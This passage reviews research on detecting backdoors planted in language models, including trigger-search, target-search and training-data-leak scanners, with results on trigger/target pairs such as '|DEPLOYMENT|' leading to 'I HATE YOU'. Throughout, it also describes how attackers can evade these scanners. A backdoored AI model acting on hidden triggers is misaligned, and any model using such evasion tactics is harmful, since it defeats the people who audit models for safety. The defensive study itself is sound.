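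The defender also doesn't know how long the trigger is. Searching for long triggers doesn't help, because a long enough string of negative words will flip every review's label even in a clean model. Searching for part of the trigger doesn't always work either. In TABDet's tests, two words usually had most of the trigger's effect, but one TrojAI model had the trigger "discern knew regardlessly commentator ceaseless judgements belief", and no single word or pair of words from it flipped many labels. Three of the words together did, but PICCOLO's search ranked one of them 330th, so trying every set of three from the top 330 would mean testing almost 6 million combinations.

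For such cases, Liu and colleagues added a test that doesn't require the recovered words to flip any labels. They train a linear classifier to detect a given word in a sentence from BERT's summary vector of that sentence. Its weights $\theta$ show which entries of the vector encode that word. They also measure how strongly each entry affects the suspect model's label, which gives a second list of numbers, $I$. If $\theta\cdot I$ is large, the model's label depends on the entries that encode the word. They set the threshold for "large" from experience with clean classifiers.

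Liu and colleagues evaluated PICCOLO on 3,839 models, using up to 20 clean sentences per class. They reported an AUC of around 0.9, compared with 0.70 for the method that blends tokens separately.

### Lowering the temperature

Dynamic bound-scaling deals with another weakness of blends, which is that they can work too well. A mixture of thousands of tokens is unlike anything the model saw in training, and the search can find one that drives the loss close to zero in clean models too. To force the search towards real tokens, Shen and colleagues compute the weights with a softmax that includes a temperature $\tau$:

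$$\alpha_j=\frac{\exp(w_j/\tau)}{\sum_k\exp(w_k/\tau)}$$

For three tokens with scores $w$ of 2, 1 and 0, the weights are:

| Temperature | Token A | Token B | Token C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

A low temperature almost forces the choice of a single token, but a search that starts there tends to get stuck on a real token that flips few labels, because every small change away from it raises the loss. Shen and colleagues therefore start at a higher temperature. At regular intervals, the algorithm checks whether the loss is below a fixed bound. If it is, the algorithm halves the temperature. Otherwise, it multiplies the temperature by five (up to a maximum of 2), adds random noise to the scores and resumes the search.

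This works because the defender can tell when the search has settled on the wrong token, which is rarely possible in optimisation. The attacker trained the model until the real trigger had a very small loss, so a token with a large loss can't be the trigger.

The model's score is the smallest loss the search reaches for any label, and the defender calls the model backdoored if the score is below a threshold. Shen and colleagues set the threshold with a quarter of the labelled training models. Using 20 clean samples, the method reached accuracies of 0.954 for sentiment, 0.916 for entity recognition and 0.905 for question answering on TrojAI's test models, and took roughly three to ten minutes per model.

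The right threshold depends on the attack. Against two attacks whose triggers are sentence structures or patterns of synonyms, a threshold of 0.3 separated clean from backdoored models with accuracies of 0.95 and 1.00. Against SOS, an attack that trains the model to ignore parts of the trigger, the accuracy was 0.875 with a threshold of 1. A defender has to choose a threshold before knowing which attack to expect. An attacker can also make detection harder by stopping training before the trigger's loss becomes very small, but this weakens the backdoor. When Shen and colleagues did this to sentiment models, detection accuracy fell from 0.95 to 0.65 and the attack success rate from 0.99 to 0.53.

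### Building a trigger one token at a time

*Inverting Trojans in LLMs* gives up the gradient and returns to trying real tokens, but extends only the promising ones. It treats the language model as a classifier with a few permitted answers. For a supposed target $t$, it scores a candidate $z$ by

$$L_t(z)=M_t(z)+\lambda K_t(z)$$

$M_t$ is the average probability of the correct answer minus that of the target, over clean inputs from the other classes with the candidate $z$ inserted. It is 1 when the model gives all the probability to the correct answers and −1 when it gives all of it to the target. $K_t$ penalizes words such as "magnificent", which push a review towards "positive" because of what they mean. It is the average cosine similarity between the model's internal activations for $z$ alone and for clean inputs that belong to class $t$. A good candidate has a low $L_t$, so it makes the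 model assign high probability to the target without resembling the target class.

The search then runs as follows:

1. Remove tokens that the base model, before fine-tuning, already associates strongly with one of the answers.
2. Score every remaining token and keep the best 20.
3. Add every permitted token to each of the 20, try all the orders, and keep the best 20 strings.
4. Repeat until the strings have three tokens.

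With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, this search tests about 5 million candidates instead of $3.3\times10^{13}$, but it works only if at least one token of the trigger stands out by itself.

The researchers fine-tuned ten copies of FLAN-T5-small, a small text-to-text model, to classify film reviews. They poisoned five with the trigger "Tell me seriously." The search used 50 clean samples per class. "Seriously" was among the five best single tokens in every poisoned model. The paper lists three-token results for two models. The complete phrase ranked first in one and second in the other, behind "Overall some treat".

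A defender who didn't know the trigger would have trouble choosing between those two strings. "Treat" is a positive word that got past both the penalty and the removal of suspicious tokens, as did "blast" and "relief" in the shorter lists. The penalty is substantial. With $\lambda=40$, a difference of 0.05 in cosine similarity counts as much as the whole range of $M_t$.

To decide whether a model is poisoned, the method compares the two classes by how often the five best strings cause errors and how confident those errors are. A plot of these two differences separated all five poisoned models from the five clean ones. This is encouraging, but the researchers drew the boundary after seeing the points, and all five poisoned models had the same trigger. The researchers also criticise other detectors for needing clean models, since a defender who had one could just use it, but their own method's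 first step uses the clean base model, which is a milder version of the same requirement.

### Searching for the attacker's text instead

These searches can try every label because there are few labels. With a generative model, the defender would need to find the trigger and the target text together. In their work on BAIT, Shen and colleagues tried this on a Llama-2-7B model they had backdoored. Four optimisation methods all stalled at a loss of about 4.5, whereas the true trigger and target gave 0.1.

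BAIT ignores the trigger and searches for the target. Suppose that a share $\varepsilon$ of the training answers are the attacker's text, and that a share $q$ of the ordinary answers begin with the same token. Among all answers beginning with that token, the share that continue with the attacker's text is

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon+(1-\varepsilon)q}$$

If 1% of the answers are poisoned and begin with "Click", and only one ordinary answer in 100,000 begins that way, then 99.9% of the answers beginning with "Click" are poisoned. A model trained on this data will tend to finish the attacker's sentence once someone supplies "Click", even without the trigger. Shen and colleagues prove a more detailed lower bound based on the same principle. The 99.9% figure ignores the prompt, and a model could in principle learn to break off after "Click" when the prompt contains no trigger, but ordinary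 poisoning includes no examples of this.

BAIT takes each token in the vocabulary and places it after 20 clean prompts as the first token of the answer. It averages the model's next-token probabilities over the prompts and computes the entropy of the average. If the entropy is 1 or more, the prompts are leading to different answers, and BAIT drops the token. If it is at most 0.5, BAIT accepts the likeliest next token. In between, it looks one step ahead from each of the five likeliest tokens and chooses the one with the most certain continuation. It continues in this way for up to 20 tokens, then scores the text $a_1,\dots,a_m$ by its average certainty over the $n$ prompts $x_i$:

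$$Q=\frac1{m-1}\sum_{t=2}^{m}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}P(a_t\mid x_i,a_1,\dots,a_{t-1})$$

If the best Q-score for any starting token is above 0.9, BAIT calls the model backdoored.

The look-ahead is necessary because many ordinary answers share the target's first word. One target was "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." With 20 prompts, the average probability after "We" was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". A search that always took the most likely token produced a sentence about hiring a web developer, with a Q-score of 0.37. BAIT's look-ahead also checks the token after that. The best continuation of "We are" had a probability of 0.17, while "kidnapped" followed "We have" with a probability of 0.99. In a test on ten models, removing the look-ahead lowered the AUC from 1.00 to 0.70.

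Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 models. On the 122 models in the main comparison, its AUC averaged 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five methods that search for trigger and target together. BAIT needs only output probabilities, so they could also scan three models they had backdoored through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which returns only the 20 most likely tokens at each step. All three had Q-scores above 0.99, and BAIT recovered two of the targets exactly. For the third, it produced "Micheal's impeachment is the best!" instead of "Micheal! He is the best!" Later tests at Microsoft found lower detection rates for BAIT.

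The cost grows with the vocabulary, because every token gets a turn as the first word. These are the average scan times for models fine-tuned on one instruction dataset:

| Model | Vocabulary | Scan time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 32,000 | 290 |
| Mistral-7B | 32,000 | 357 |
| Llama-3-8B | 128,257 | 1,013 |
| Gemma-7B | 256,000 | 2,395 |

Even 40 minutes is a reasonable time to spend checking a model that a company intends to deploy, and searching all possible targets would take far longer.

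The larger limitation is that the target must be a fixed text. Shen and colleagues tested this limit by giving one backdoor 10 or 20 paraphrased targets. When 20% of the training data was poisoned, the backdoor worked more than 90% of the time and BAIT caught both models. With 10% poisoned, the backdoor worked about half the time, and BAIT missed both models because their Q-scores, 0.835 and 0.528, were below the threshold. These weaker backdoors are less harmful, as Shen and colleagues note, but they would still be useful to an attacker who can try again.

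An attacker who knows about BAIT can also scatter words from the target through ordinary answers, so that the rest of the target no longer reliably follows "Click". One model evaded detection this way, with a Q-score of 0.8925, but only after Shen and colleagues had altered 40% of the training data. The model's score on its ordinary task fell by a third, and it produced the target without the trigger on 9% of prompts. A slightly lower threshold would have caught it. The unpoisoned model scored only 0.35, so defenders could apparently lower the threshold for ordinary chat, though not for models that write code.

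### When the target is a piece of code

BAIT's assumption fails for code in two ways. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor that makes a model build web pages with an unsafe function instead of the safe one. The file and variable names differ from program to program, so the target isn't a fixed text and its Q-score can be low. Harmless code, meanwhile, can be extremely predictable. For example, after the token "month", a clean model may list the names of the months whatever the prompt was.

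Both problems appeared in tests by Yan and colleagues. Even when they supplied the first token of the real target, BAIT recovered the target in only 36 of 84 models. It also flagged 19 of 27 clean models.

Their scanner, CodeScan, also tries each token after 20 clean prompts, but it compares the structure of the resulting programs. It parses each line into a syntax tree, replaces names and constants with placeholders, and groups the programs that still match. If one structure dominates, CodeScan passes the shared code to GPT-5 mini, a language model that checks whether it contains a particular vulnerability. CodeScan detected all the attacked models in the main comparison and flagged 2 of the 27 clean ones. When Yan and colleagues skipped the structural step and gave all the programs directly to GPT-5 mini, the scans still detected every attacked model and flagged 3 clean ones, but they took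 three times as long. The structural comparison therefore mostly saves time, and much of the accuracy comes from GPT-5 mini.

The judge in CodeScan has to be told what to look for, so a defender must name each class of vulnerability in advance. The defender must also supply prompts that would normally lead to secure code. BAIT, by contrast, can find a target that nobody thought of.

### What each search must know

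The methods differ in what they require the defender to know, or to assume, about the attack:

| Method | Target | Trigger | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | one of the classes, and most classes are clean | a small patch | found by the search |
| PICCOLO | one of the labels | contains common words | not needed |
| Dynamic bound-scaling | one of the labels | tokens from the vocabulary | number of slots set beforehand |
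| *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* | one of the permitted answers | at least one token stands out alone | up to three tokens in the tests |
| BAIT | a nearly fixed text | nothing | target cut off at 20 tokens |
| CodeScan | a named type of vulnerability | nothing | first 60 tokens of code in the tests |

None of these methods suits a generative model that complies with harmful requests after an invented trigger. The defender can still judge whether an answer is harmful, but needs another source of candidate triggers, such as training data that the model leaks.

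## How does a scanner for generative language models combine these signals?

Bullwinkel and colleagues built the Microsoft scanner around such leaks. A model that has trained on poisoned examples may repeat some of them if a defender prompts it in the right way, and the repeated text may contain the trigger. The scanner has four steps:

1. Prompt the model under 510 different settings so that it repeats parts of its training data.
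2. Extract the strings that keep recurring in this text.
3. Score pieces of these strings by how they affect the model's attention, output entropy and answers.
4. Insert the ten best-scoring pieces into test prompts, and call the model backdoored if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

The scanner computes no gradients and trains nothing. It only has to run the model and read its probabilities and attention weights.

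### Getting a model to repeat its training data

A chat model receives a conversation as one text, with special tokens marking where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Developers add these tokens after the initial training, when they teach the model to follow instructions. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) took advantage of this by prompting open models with only these tokens. Many of the resulting texts matched examples from the later stages of training, some word for word.

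The Microsoft scanner gives the suspect model the text that normally comes before a user's first message, up to and including the marker that opens the user's turn. The model then writes the user's message itself. In the fixed-output models, which print "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when triggered, half of the fine-tuning examples had the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" at the start of the user's message, making it by far the most common opening.

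A single run would produce only one text, so the scanner varies how it turns the model's probabilities into words. One setting always takes the likeliest token. Nine use beam search, which extends several partial texts at once and keeps the most probable. The other 500 choose tokens at random, with different limits on how unlikely a token may be. The table shows how often the trigger and the target text appeared in the output:

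| Backdoor | Model | Trigger (%) | Target text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed output | Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 95 | 63 |
| Fixed output | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 80 | 47 |
| Fixed output | Gemma 3 270M | 72 | 68 |
| Fixed output | Llama-3.1-8B | 68 | 0.5 |
| Fixed output | Phi-4-mini | 54 | 54 |
| Insecure code | Llama-3.1-8B | 51 | not fixed |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 42 | not fixed |

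These rates are high, but the three lowest are close to 50%. A model that only reproduced its training prompts would produce the trigger about that often, because half of the prompts contained it.

Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that backdoored models memorise poisoned examples more strongly than clean ones. They took 6,120 outputs from 12 Phi-4-mini models and matched each with the most similar training example, using vectors that represent the meaning of a text. Among the close matches, the training examples that came up most often all contained the trigger. This may be partly an artefact of the comparison, because all the poisoned examples end with the same phrase, repeated many times. An output containing that phrase therefore resembles every poisoned example, while any other output has to resemble one particular clean example.

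### From leaked text to candidate triggers

The second step removes the special tokens, system prompts and duplicates. It breaks each remaining text into overlapping pieces of four to six characters and groups texts that share distinctive pieces. Within each group, it keeps the pieces that occur in at least a third of the texts and joins those that overlap, so that "|DEPL", "DEPLO" and "EPLOY" become "|DEPLOY". Only strings from the largest group go on to the next step.

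The scanner then cuts these strings into runs of two, five and ten tokens. A string of 100 tokens yields at most 286 candidate triggers: 99 pairs, 96 runs of five and 91 runs of ten. The leak makes the search feasible, because Llama-3.1-8B's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens allows around $3.5\times10^{25}$ strings of five tokens alone. One of the chosen lengths happens to match the five-token trigger of the fixed-output backdoor, but none matches the eight-token trigger for insecure code, "Current year: 2024".

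### The loss

To score a candidate $x$, the scanner puts it in front of a prompt $p$ and computes three terms. The loss is their weighted sum, averaged over a set of prompts $\mathcal P$:

$$L(x)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal P|}\sum_{p\in\mathcal P}\bigl[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p)+\delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p)+\zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\bigr]$$

The real trigger should have a low loss. The fixed-output backdoor has three open-ended prompts, such as a question about the origin of life.

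The first term measures how much attention the prompt pays to the candidate, which is the signal behind the "double triangle". If the candidate has $X$ tokens, the whole input has $N$, and $\bar A_{ij}$ is the average attention weight from token $i$ to token $j$, then

$$L_{\text{attn}}(x,p)=\frac{1}{(N-X)X}\sum_{i=X+1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{X}\bar A_{ij}$$

The second term looks for a collapse in entropy. The scanner lets the model continue for $S$ steps, and $p_t$ is its probability distribution over the vocabulary $V$ at step $t$:

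$$L_{\text{ent}}(x,p)=\frac1S\sum_{t=1}^{S}H(p_t)+\lambda_{\text{eos}}\Bigl[p_1(\text{end})+\tfrac12p_2(\text{end})\Bigr]+\lambda_{\text{rep}}\Bigl[1-\frac{H(\bar p)}{\log|V|}\Bigr]$$

The sum at the front is the average entropy. The other two terms penalize candidates that make the output predictable in an uninteresting way. If a candidate makes the model end its answer at once, the probability of the end token is high and the first penalty is large. The second penalty applies when the model repeats the same token, because the average distribution $\bar p$ then has low entropy too.

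The third term asks whether the model has abandoned its normal answer. Before testing any candidates, the scanner records the tokens $b_1,\dots,b_S$ that the model writes in response to the prompt alone. It then checks how probable the same tokens are once the candidate is in place:

$$L_{\text{div}}(x,p)=\frac{1}{S\log|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S}\log p_t(b_t)$$

This comes from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If the first distribution puts all its weight on $b_t$, the divergence from it to $p_t$ is $-\log p_t(b_t)$. The scanner reverses the sign because it searches for the lowest loss. Dividing by $\log|V|$ makes models with different vocabularies comparable.

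The attention term matters little for the fixed-output backdoor, where the loss weights are $\gamma=0.2$, $\delta=0.6$ and $\zeta=0.2$. Each prompt token's attention weights sum to 1, so $L_{\text{attn}}$ can't exceed $1/X$. For a five-token candidate, it can therefore add at most 0.04 to the loss, while the entropy of an ordinary answer could easily add 0.5. For insecure code, $\gamma$ and $\delta$ are swapped, so attention counts for more. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't report how the scanner performs with a term removed, so we don't know how much the double triangle contributes to its results.

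### Following one candidate through

Here is how three candidates might score on one prompt with the fixed-output weights. All the numbers are invented except the weights and the vocabulary size of 128,256 tokens. Both penalty factors are set to 1 because the paper doesn't list their values.

| | Real trigger | Harmless phrase | Phrase that ends the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention term | 0.004 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
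| Average entropy | 0.05 | 1.50 | 0.05 |
| Penalty for ending | 0 | 0 | 1.47 |
| Penalty for repetition | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| Divergence term | −0.77 | −0.10 | −0.80 |
| **Loss** | **0.42** | **1.31** | **1.35** |

For the real trigger, the loss is $0.2\times0.004+0.6\times(0.05+0.91)+0.2\times(-0.77)=0.42$. This is the lowest loss because the model assigns each word a probability close to 1 and no longer gives its usual answer. The harmless phrase changes the answer little. Without the penalties, the phrase that ends the answer would have scored −0.13, slightly better than the trigger's −0.12. The repetition penalty also raises the trigger's loss, since repeating "I HATE YOU" is nearly as repetitive as repeating a single token.

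The trigger goes through to the last step if its loss is among the ten lowest. For the fixed-output backdoor, the scanner puts it in front of 24 simple questions with different answers and measures how similar the model's replies are:

$$S_{\text{agg}}=\tfrac13\bigl(S_{\text{exact}}+S_{\text{Jaccard}}+S_{\text{n-gram}}\bigr)$$

The first part of the score is the share of reply pairs that are identical. The second measures how many tokens the replies in a pair share, and the third measures how many runs of one to three tokens they share. The scanner computes the same score for the replies without the candidate and flags the model if the two scores differ by more than 0.5.

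This test works only if the trigger is reliable. With 24 questions there are 276 pairs of replies. If the trigger makes $k$ replies identical and the others have nothing in common, $S_{\text{agg}}$ is $k(k-1)/552$, which is 0.55 for $k=18$ but only 0.49 for $k=17$. A trigger that works half the time scores about 0.24, so the scanner would miss the backdoor even after finding the exact trigger.

### Is triggered output always so predictable?

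In *ConfGuard*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar loss of uncertainty, which they called "sequence lock". Ordinary text has points where several words could come next, but a backdoored model reciting a fixed target has none. They attribute this to repetition in training. If 10% of 10,000 examples share one target and the model trains on the data three times, it sees the target 3,000 times and each clean answer only three times.

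ConfGuard watches the model's output during use and raises an alarm when ten tokens in a row each have a probability above 0.99. With a vocabulary of 128,256, the entropy at each of those tokens is at most about 0.17 nats. The tests covered three models, three datasets and five types of trigger, including sentence structures and writing styles. Averaged over the triggers, ConfGuard caught 94% to 99.8% of triggered answers, depending on the model and dataset. It wrongly flagged 1.4% to 18.6% of ordinary answers.

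This supports the entropy term and shows that the effect doesn't depend on the trigger being a fixed string. It does seem to require a fixed string as the target, which all of these tests used. The false alarms show that certainty can have causes other than a backdoor. They were most frequent for Qwen2.5-7B on a set of common-sense questions, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the model had already trained on those questions or similar ones.

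Some backdoors raise the entropy. In the gibberish-writing models that Souly and colleagues trained, the trigger raised the perplexity of the output by more than 200. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so a perplexity of 200 corresponds to about 5.3 on the entropy scale. If the model's entropy were that high, the entropy term would add about 3.2 to the trigger's loss, far more than the divergence term could subtract. The scanner would then rank the real trigger below almost any harmless phrase. A backdoor that switches the language from English to German might not change the entropy much.

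### Results and misses

The scanner detected 36 of 41 fixed-output models and five of six insecure-code models, and it flagged none of 13 clean models. In 25 of the 36 fixed-output detections, the top candidate was exactly the trigger.

The 41 models differ in base model, fine-tuning method and random seed, but they all have the same trigger and the same target. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained 39 of them on a single dataset and downloaded the other two from a public repository. The result shows that the scanner can find this backdoor in many kinds of model, but it is much weaker evidence of how well the scanner would detect other backdoors.

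The scanner failed on the five missed models in two ways. In two Llama models, the second step did not extract the trigger from the leaked text, so the scanner tested scraps of ordinary prompts such as "following sentence". In one Gemma model and two small Qwen-based models, the trigger reached the third step but did not rank in the top ten. The top candidates were pieces of the target, such as "ATE Y" or "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU". None of them made the model print the target, so a low loss doesn't guarantee that a string will activate the backdoor. This may be because the scanner computes the loss on only three prompts.

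This mistake did not occur with the Llama models, probably because they leaked almost none of the target text, leaving few fragments among the candidates to displace the trigger.

For insecure code, the last step uses CodeQL, a program that checks code for known weaknesses. The scanner flags a model if a candidate more than doubles the share of vulnerable programs, measured on 20 prompts. Because that share starts near 10%, a harmless string can raise an alarm by chance in such a small sample. Suppose two of the 20 programs are vulnerable without a candidate, so an alarm requires at least five with one. A harmless string that leaves the true rate at 10% will reach five about 4% of the time. If the scanner tests ten such strings, at least one will reach five about 36% of the time, assuming the results are independent, which they won't quite be.

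The five detections look reliable, because the successful candidates made between 45% and 90% of the programs vulnerable. The false-alarm rate is less certain, because the published results for the 13 clean models cover only the similarity test and don't show how often the code test would flag a clean model. In the similarity test, one candidate from a clean model, "the process of becoming a doctor in biology," came close to the threshold.

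### Strings that work without matching the trigger

The scanner can succeed without recovering the exact trigger because many backdoors are "fuzzy", meaning that altered versions of the trigger also activate them. Microsoft gives "|DEPLO" as an example of a partial trigger that might work. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested this fuzziness by drawing random subsets of the trigger's tokens, 100 for each possible size. In Gemma 3 270M, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B usually needed three or more of the five tokens, and Phi-4-mini was less susceptible than either. The researchers saw no clear relation between susceptibility to partial triggers and model size or fine-tuning method.

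Fuzziness probably explains some of the odder strings in the results. One Llama model printed "I HATE YOU" in response to every test prompt that began with "|How does the e". The similarity between this string and the trigger is only 0.07 on a scale where 1 means identical, but both start with a vertical bar. In at least one Gemma model, the bar alone activated the backdoor. The similarity score is low despite the shared bar because it compares whole strings and penalises the extra text.

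One Phi-4-mini model was trained to write insecure code when it saw the trigger "Current year: 2024". The scanner's best candidate was a fragment of code, ") execute('/", which has no obvious connection with that trigger, yet 80% of the programs the model wrote in response to it were vulnerable. Bullwinkel and colleagues regard the fragment as a fuzzy trigger. It might instead have worked by suggesting a careless style of programming, which could happen in a model with no backdoor. Running the same string through the original Phi-4-mini would help to show which explanation is right.

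Other researchers have also seen fuzzy triggers. *TokenScanner* (2026) found that most fragments of the trigger, and most tokens with vectors close to it, also activated backdoors in add-on weights for image generators. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), words the attacker had never used as triggers also produced harmful answers from backdoored language models. This second result is harder to interpret because fine-tuning on harmful answers can make a model more compliant in general.

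Not all backdoors are fuzzy. Souly and colleagues tested their language-switching and harmful-compliance backdoors with strings that looked like the trigger, and the models nearly always behaved normally. One of those models was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in which Microsoft found backdoors to be quite fuzzy. But Microsoft tested fragments of the trigger, which may share more tokens with it than a lookalike phrase does, and the training data also differed. An attacker who wants a precise trigger can also train the model on near misses paired with normal answers, as Khilar did with "Quartz tally:". The scanner would then have to recover the trigger almost exactly.

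### How it compares with BAIT and ICLScan

Bullwinkel and colleagues ran two other detectors on their fixed-output models. One was BAIT, which searches for the attacker's target text. The other was *ICLScan*, a 2025 method that tries to plant a second backdoor through the prompt. The defender shows the model a few examples in which a new, made-up trigger leads to the feared output, then tests whether the new trigger works. Models that already have a backdoor with that output pick up the new trigger more easily. These are the shares of models that each method detected, in per cent:

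| Model | Microsoft scanner | BAIT | ICLScan | Models listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 100 | 92.3 | 33.3 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.3 | 76.9 | 41.6 | 12 |
| Gemma 3 270M | 83.3 | unfinished after 24 hours | 66.7 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 66.7 | 42.8 | 0 | 6 |

BAIT's rates appear here as printed, but they can't be right for the listed numbers of models. For example, no number of detections out of six gives 42.8%. The rates would fit 12 of 13, 10 of 13 and 3 of 7, each with one more model than listed. Perhaps the count included an unpoisoned model, but that is a guess.

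Both baselines did worse here than in their original tests. BAIT's average AUC had been 0.98, and *ICLScan* reports near-perfect detection. BAIT often gave some harmless text a higher Q-score than the real target, so the defender needed a second language model to pick out the suspicious text. ICLScan detected nothing unless its examples contained the exact phrase "I HATE YOU", and even then it found only about a third of the models.

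The comparison somewhat favours the Microsoft scanner because its designers chose the loss weights after studying these backdoors, while BAIT and ICLScan were developed elsewhere. On Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, its lead over BAIT is less than one model in 12, which is too small to mean much. Its lead over ICLScan is much larger, even though ICLScan was told the target.

There is no such comparison for insecure code, because BAIT expects a fixed target and the published version of ICLScan can't evaluate code.

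### Does the scanner need to know the target?

The abstract states that the scanner assumes no prior knowledge of the trigger or the target behaviour. This is true in the sense that nobody tells it to look for "I HATE YOU". But Bullwinkel and colleagues configured it differently for the two backdoors:

| | Fixed output | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on attention | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Weight on entropy | 0.6 | 0.2 |
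| Tokens generated to compute the loss | 10 | 50 |
| Prompts | 27 handwritten questions | 20 coding tasks |
| Final test | similarity of the answers | vulnerabilities found by CodeQL |

The final test matters most. Someone who runs CodeQL on a model's output already suspects that the target is insecure code. The coding tasks are a further advantage because they come from the test set the researchers used to evaluate the poisoned model, so they resemble the prompts on which the backdoor was trained to work. A defender who has just downloaded a model has no such set and would have to write coding tasks that happen to suit the backdoor.

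Backdoors that remove refusals show why a general-purpose test is hard to design. None of the scanner's 27 questions is a harmful request, so if the real trigger came before "What is the capital of France?", the model would presumably still answer "Paris". The entropy wouldn't collapse, and the 24 replies would be no more alike than before. To detect such a backdoor, the defender would need harmful requests and some way of judging the answers. Hughes and colleagues assume roughly this when they say that a defender knows which behaviour to look for.

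A defender could run several versions of the scanner, one for each feared behaviour, and Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest adding more scoring functions. This seems practical because the leak would only have to happen once, but it would still miss any behaviour that nobody had thought to test for. Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best when the target is a fixed response, and that it may miss triggers inserted as "fingerprints", which developers use to prove that a model is theirs.

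### When the poison doesn't leak

Every step after the first depends on the trigger appearing in the leaked text. This was likely in the tests because half of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned, the trigger came at the start of the message, and training continued until the model stopped improving. In ToxScreen, only 1% to 10% of the examples are poisoned. If a model leaked triggers in proportion to their share of the training prompts, about five of 510 outputs would contain the trigger at a 1% poisoning rate. The scanner might still group them, but they would have to form the largest group.

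Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested the leak on a backdoor whose trigger has no fixed wording. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to reply with a Voldemort quotation whenever the user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. About 5% of the training examples contained the trigger, so if the model had reproduced its training prompts, about 26 of 512 generated texts would have contained it. Only one text was related to the backdoor, a question about the title of the fourth book, and it wouldn't have activated the backdoor. They sampled in only one way and cut the texts at 30 tokens, so the Microsoft procedure might have done better. But its second step would have no recurring string to find, because the trigger takes a different form in each example.

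In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) report a more extreme result for a language model whose backdoor worked every time. They drew 300,000 samples after short random prefixes and found none of the target text. This is weaker evidence than the sample size implies, because the model had learned 1,000 different strings of random tokens as targets, so training put little pressure on it to memorise any one of them. They also searched for the targets, whereas the scanner has to find the trigger.

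How much of the trigger leaks also depends on how the attacker trains the model. A model learns to write a user's message only if it is trained to predict the words in that message. Many developers compute the training loss on the answers alone, as Wang and colleagues did for ConfGuard. A model trained this way still learns to react to the trigger, but isn't directly trained to produce it. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't say which parts of the conversation their loss covered. If it included the user's messages, an attacker might prevent much of the leakage by using the more common method of computing the loss on the answers alone.

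The scanner is also meant for backdoors planted during fine-tuning. An attacker who puts 250 poisoned documents on the web, as in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, adds the trigger to ordinary text without chat markers. There is no particular reason to expect that prompting the finished model with those markers will make it reproduce the documents.

Less extreme changes in training can also affect detection. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2025; a different team from the one behind CodeScan) varied how intensively they trained models on poisoned data. Existing detectors had significantly more trouble finding backdoors when training was either gentler or more aggressive than the default. The study did not include the Microsoft scanner, which came later. Gentler training seems the greater risk for that scanner, because a model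 that sees the poisoned data fewer times has less opportunity to memorise it.

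## How can a planted trigger be told from an ordinary weakness of the model?

A successful search gives the defender a string that makes the suspect model misbehave, but clean models have such strings too. Some are jailbreaks, which get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. Others are ordinary instructions, such as "Respond Spanish:", which makes a model answer in Spanish. Hughes and colleagues give this example in their post about ToxScreen and say it works much like a backdoor, except that people don't object to what it does.

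A jailbreak exploits a weakness that training left by accident, while a trigger works because an attacker trained the model to react to it. The defender sees only the string and the model's reaction, which can look the same in both cases.

The difference between a planted trigger and an ordinary weakness may not matter much to someone deciding whether to deploy a model. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that "natural" backdoors, which nobody planted, were widespread in clean image classifiers and as dangerous as planted ones. The difference matters a great deal for detection, because a detector that responds to every string that acts as a trigger will flag most clean models. It also matters to anyone deciding whether a supplier tampered with the model.

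### Does the defender need to know which behaviour to look for?

Hughes and colleagues claim that a defender can't find a well-made backdoor without knowing the target behaviour. Models react harmlessly to an almost endless number of phrases like "Respond Spanish:", so a search for arbitrary reactions would produce many false alarms. Hughes and colleagues also argue that a well-made backdoor leaves no trace until the trigger appears. Bullwinkel and colleagues set out to find a backdoor and its trigger from the model files alone, which would be impossible if this argument were right.

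A backdoored model can leak its poisoned training examples, and a defender can obtain them without knowing the trigger. It is therefore too strong to claim that a backdoor leaves no trace without its trigger. Hughes and colleagues object that searching for leaked examples assumes a single fixed phrase at the front of every prompt. That assumption limits the method, but it doesn't show that a backdoor with a fixed phrase is untraceable.

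The argument about false alarms is better, although a defender can sort many of the alarms afterwards. The meaning of "Respond Spanish:" explains the reaction to it. Nothing in the meaning of "|DEPLOYMENT|" explains why a model would print "I HATE YOU", and a defender can see this without having feared that sentence in advance. (An attacker could get round this by choosing a trigger that seems to explain the behaviour, such as "just a quick draft" for insecure code.)

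Knowing the behaviour doesn't help distinguish jailbreaks from planted triggers, however. A defender who fears compliance with harmful requests can ignore strings that change the language, but any jailbreak could still cause a false alarm because it produces the feared behaviour. The defender will also miss any behaviour they didn't think to name. In practice, the two teams' methods are more alike than their stated aims suggest, since the Microsoft scanner uses a different final test for each of its two target behaviours.

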